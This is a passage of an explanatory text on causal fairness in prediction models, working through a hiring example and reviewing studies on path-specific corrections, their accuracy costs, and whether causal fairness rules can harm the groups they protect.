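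Return to the employer that adds an interview. References are M₁ = 2A + Z + noise, the interview mark is M₂ = 0.4A + 0.4M₁ + 0.2Z + noise, and the score is 0.2M₁ + 0.5M₂ + Z. Suppose the employer forbids the effect of religion on references but permits its direct effect on interviews, because the interview tests a language that the job requires and more members speak it. Take a member from a selective school with a reference rating of 3.5 and an interview mark of 2.0:

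1. Infer the noise terms. They are 3.5 − 2 − 1 = 0.5 for the references and 2.0 − 0.4 − 1.4 − 0.2 = 0 for the interview.
2. Recompute the references without the effect of membership: 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.
3. Recompute the interview mark from the new references, keeping the permitted 0.4: 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.2.
4. Compute the score from the corrected values: 0.3 + 0.6 + 1 = 1.9, down from 2.7.

The correction removes 0.8 points from every member and leaves the permitted 0.2, so the gap falls from 1.6 to 0.8. The member keeps the credit for references that were 0.5 better than expected. Kilbertus and colleagues' approach would instead give references a weight of −0.2, so that their direct contribution cancels their contribution through the interview. This closes the same paths but discards the credit for the better references.

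The method fails when the fitted equations are wrong. Suppose membership adds 3 points to the references of people from selective schools and 1 point to everyone else's. A linear regression estimates an average effect of 2. Subtracting 2 leaves a selective-school member one point above the references they would have had as a non-member, and an ordinary-school member one point below. Both errors end up in the estimated noise, which therefore depends on religion. A developer can check for this by comparing the average noise of members and non-members from the same kind of school.

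Chiappa and Gillam add a hidden variable for each input that needs correcting, and a penalty that makes the variable's distribution similar in each group. Kusner and colleagues argue against such penalties because a sound causal model does not need them and they do not make an unsound one fair. Both arguments have merit, since the penalty can reveal and reduce a bad fit but cannot show that the corrected values are the ones a person would have had.

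Chiappa and Gillam tested their method on three datasets. In a version of the Berkeley data to which they had added direct discrimination against women, a model using department alone was right 67.9% of the time, and their method reached 67.1%. On Adult, forbidding the same paths as Nabi and Shpitser, the accuracy of the corrected predictions depended on how long they trained with the penalty:

| Training steps | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
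|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (penalty starts) | 82.9% | 81.7% |
| 8,000 | 82.9% | 80.2% |
| 15,000 | 82.7% | 79.4% |
| 20,000 | 80.6% | 74.0% |

The first row is the most accurate, but at that stage the hidden variable for marital status still differed greatly between men and women. The last row is no better than a dummy classifier. Fairness along these paths appears to lower accuracy by about three percentage points, much less than the ten lost by averaging over the mediators. On German credit data, where the direct effect of sex and its effect through savings, housing and checking-account status were forbidden, the correction barely reduced accuracy.

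### When the developer needs to know the attribute

Most of these methods need A during training, and some need it again for each new person.

| Method | What the developer assumes | A in training | A at prediction | Paths left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over A | Nothing about causes | Yes | No | Indirect and backdoor |
| Unaffected variables only | Which variables A affects | No | No | Backdoor |
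| Repairing the data | Which variables are admissible | Yes | No | Admissible and backdoor |
| Tuning derivatives | A diagram | Yes | Any value, if the tuning succeeds | Permitted and backdoor |
| Separate targets for each effect | A diagram with limited hidden causes | Yes | Usually | Permitted |
| Residuals or hidden causes | Equations for affected inputs | Yes | Yes | Backdoor |
| Partial correction | Equations along each forbidden path | Yes | Yes | Permitted and backdoor |

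To close the path through references, the employer must either discard the references or correct them using each applicant's religion, A. Any score of the form wM + vZ passes on 2w points of the effect of membership, so without A the path closes only if w is zero. Using A to correct the references faces the closest legal scrutiny.

A developer who is not allowed to record A for customers might still be able to train with it. For example, the employer could ask a sample of past recruits for their religion, fit a model with A on that sample, and apply the averaged score to new applicants without asking them. That would stop schooling from serving as a proxy for religion, but it would leave the path through references open.

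### The accuracy cost of each path

The table compares the scores in the running example. Extra error is the increase in mean squared error over the original score. The last two columns assume that the groups are equal in size and that a person keeps the same noise when their religion changes.

| Score | Gap | Extra error | Change if one person became a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5M + Z | 1.6 | 0 | +1.0 |
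| 0.3 + 1.9Z | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 0.5 + 1.5Z | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5(M − 2A) + Z + 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5M + Z − 1.6A + 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | −0.6 |

Correcting the references adds half as much error as dropping them, for the same gap. The error is measured against the managers' ratings, which include the effect of religion on references, so a score that excludes this effect must differ from them. Edström and colleagues therefore describe some loss of accuracy as expected and even desirable.

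Plečko and Bareinboim divide the increase in a model's error among the paths the developer closes. The path-specific excess loss is the increase from closing one more path. It depends on the order in which the paths are closed, so they average it over every possible order, which gives the Shapley value.

For a linear score that meets their separate targets, the employer's costs are:

| Order | Cost of closing the indirect path | Cost of closing the backdoor paths |
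|---|---|---|
| Indirect first | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Backdoor first | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The total is 1.36 either way, which is all the variation in the ratings that the inputs can predict. Holding every effect at zero forces all the weights to zero, so everyone gets the same score. Subtracting 1.6A closes the same gap with a loss of 0.64, because it lets a negative direct effect offset the others. The loss from imposing fairness therefore depends heavily on whether the definition allows one effect to offset another.

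On the Broward County data, Plečko and Bareinboim measured the cost in AUC:

| Effect of race removed | Loss of AUC | Reduction in the gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Negligible | Not reported in the text |
| Indirect, through the criminal record | About 0.12 | About 5 points |
| Spurious, through age and sex | About 0.06 | About 3 points |

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and Edström and colleagues reached 0.75 on the same data without constraints, so losing 0.18 would remove most of the model's gain over guessing. Closing the backdoor paths reduced the gap slightly more per unit of accuracy lost, although the difference is small enough for rounding to matter. In the example, a team uses these figures to propose a predictor without the direct and spurious effects. The imaginary court discussed earlier made the opposite choice, accepting age and sex but rejecting the criminal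 record. The figures show which path can be closed with the least loss of accuracy, but not which path is unfair.

In 2018 US census data on salaries, closing the indirect path from sex, through education, family status and work, reduced accuracy the most. Closing the direct path gave the best trade-off, substantially reducing the gap with a small loss of accuracy.

Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy almost always conflict when fairness is defined causally. Other researchers have found little or no conflict, but they often study definitions such as equalised odds, which a perfect predictor satisfies. If a criminal record affected reoffending, even a perfect predictor would violate a requirement to close the path from race through that record.

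### Whether causal rules can harm the people they protect

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) argues that causal fairness rules can defeat their own purpose. The paper simulates 100,000 applicants to a college with a fixed number of places. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect academic preparation and test scores, and the college sees only race and the test score. For each of several causal rules, the paper finds the best admissions policy that obeys the rule. In every case, some other policy would admit more students from the disadvantaged group and produce more graduates.

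They prove that this holds for almost every possible population, under mild conditions. Every decision-maker who values graduation and is neutral or positive about diversity would prefer some policy that breaks the rule. The theorem is about decision-makers' preferences, not the welfare of each group, so it does not show that causal rules leave every group worse off, as is sometimes claimed. With a fixed number of places, a policy that admits fewer people from one group admits more from the other.

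In the simulation, the counterfactually fair policy is a lottery that admits everyone with the same probability. The proof is short if an applicant with any score could have had any other score as a member of the other race:

1. Take the type of applicant with the highest chance of admission.
2. Counterfactual fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance over all the scores the applicant might have had as a member of the other race.
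3. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everyone of the other race has the highest chance too.
4. The same requirement, applied to each remaining applicant, gives them that chance as well.

If the college also had a variable that race does not affect, such as age, it could select on age but still not on test scores. Similarly, if an applicant's references could have been anything had the applicant belonged to the other religion, the employer would have to rank people on schooling alone.

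This result does not apply to the employer because membership adds exactly 2 points to everyone's references. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that if race shifts every score by the same amount, a college can use test scores with cut-offs that differ by that amount. They expect exact shifts to be rare, and they are probably right. Correcting references with M − 2A is therefore only approximately fair in practice, but the strict rule would leave the employer with much less information.

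One reply to the broader objection is that the preferences in the theorem count only graduation and diversity. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself for race to affect admission through unequal schooling has a reason to accept fewer graduates, and the theorem does not cover that person. Another reply is that the policies that beat the causal rules generally set a different cut-off for each racial group. A US college could not lawfully do this after the Supreme Court's 2023 decision, so the theorem may be comparing the causal rules with a policy that is not available.

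The lottery results from requiring fairness for every combination of race and test score. Rules that limit only average effects, like the training targets Plečko and Bareinboim use, do not force a lottery, although Nilforoshan and colleagues show that other policies typically still outperform the ones that follow these rules. Plečko and Bareinboim treat this loss as something to measure and weigh, as employment law does with business necessity.

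Finally, graduation may reflect the disadvantage that the rule is meant to remove. Kusner and colleagues make this argument about outcomes in general, and in the simulation race affects graduation through preparation. But a student who is admitted without adequate preparation and leaves without a degree is worse off, whatever caused the lack of preparation. A college could address this by spending money on preparation, which changes the path itself, whereas a causal rule on admissions changes only how the college responds to the path.
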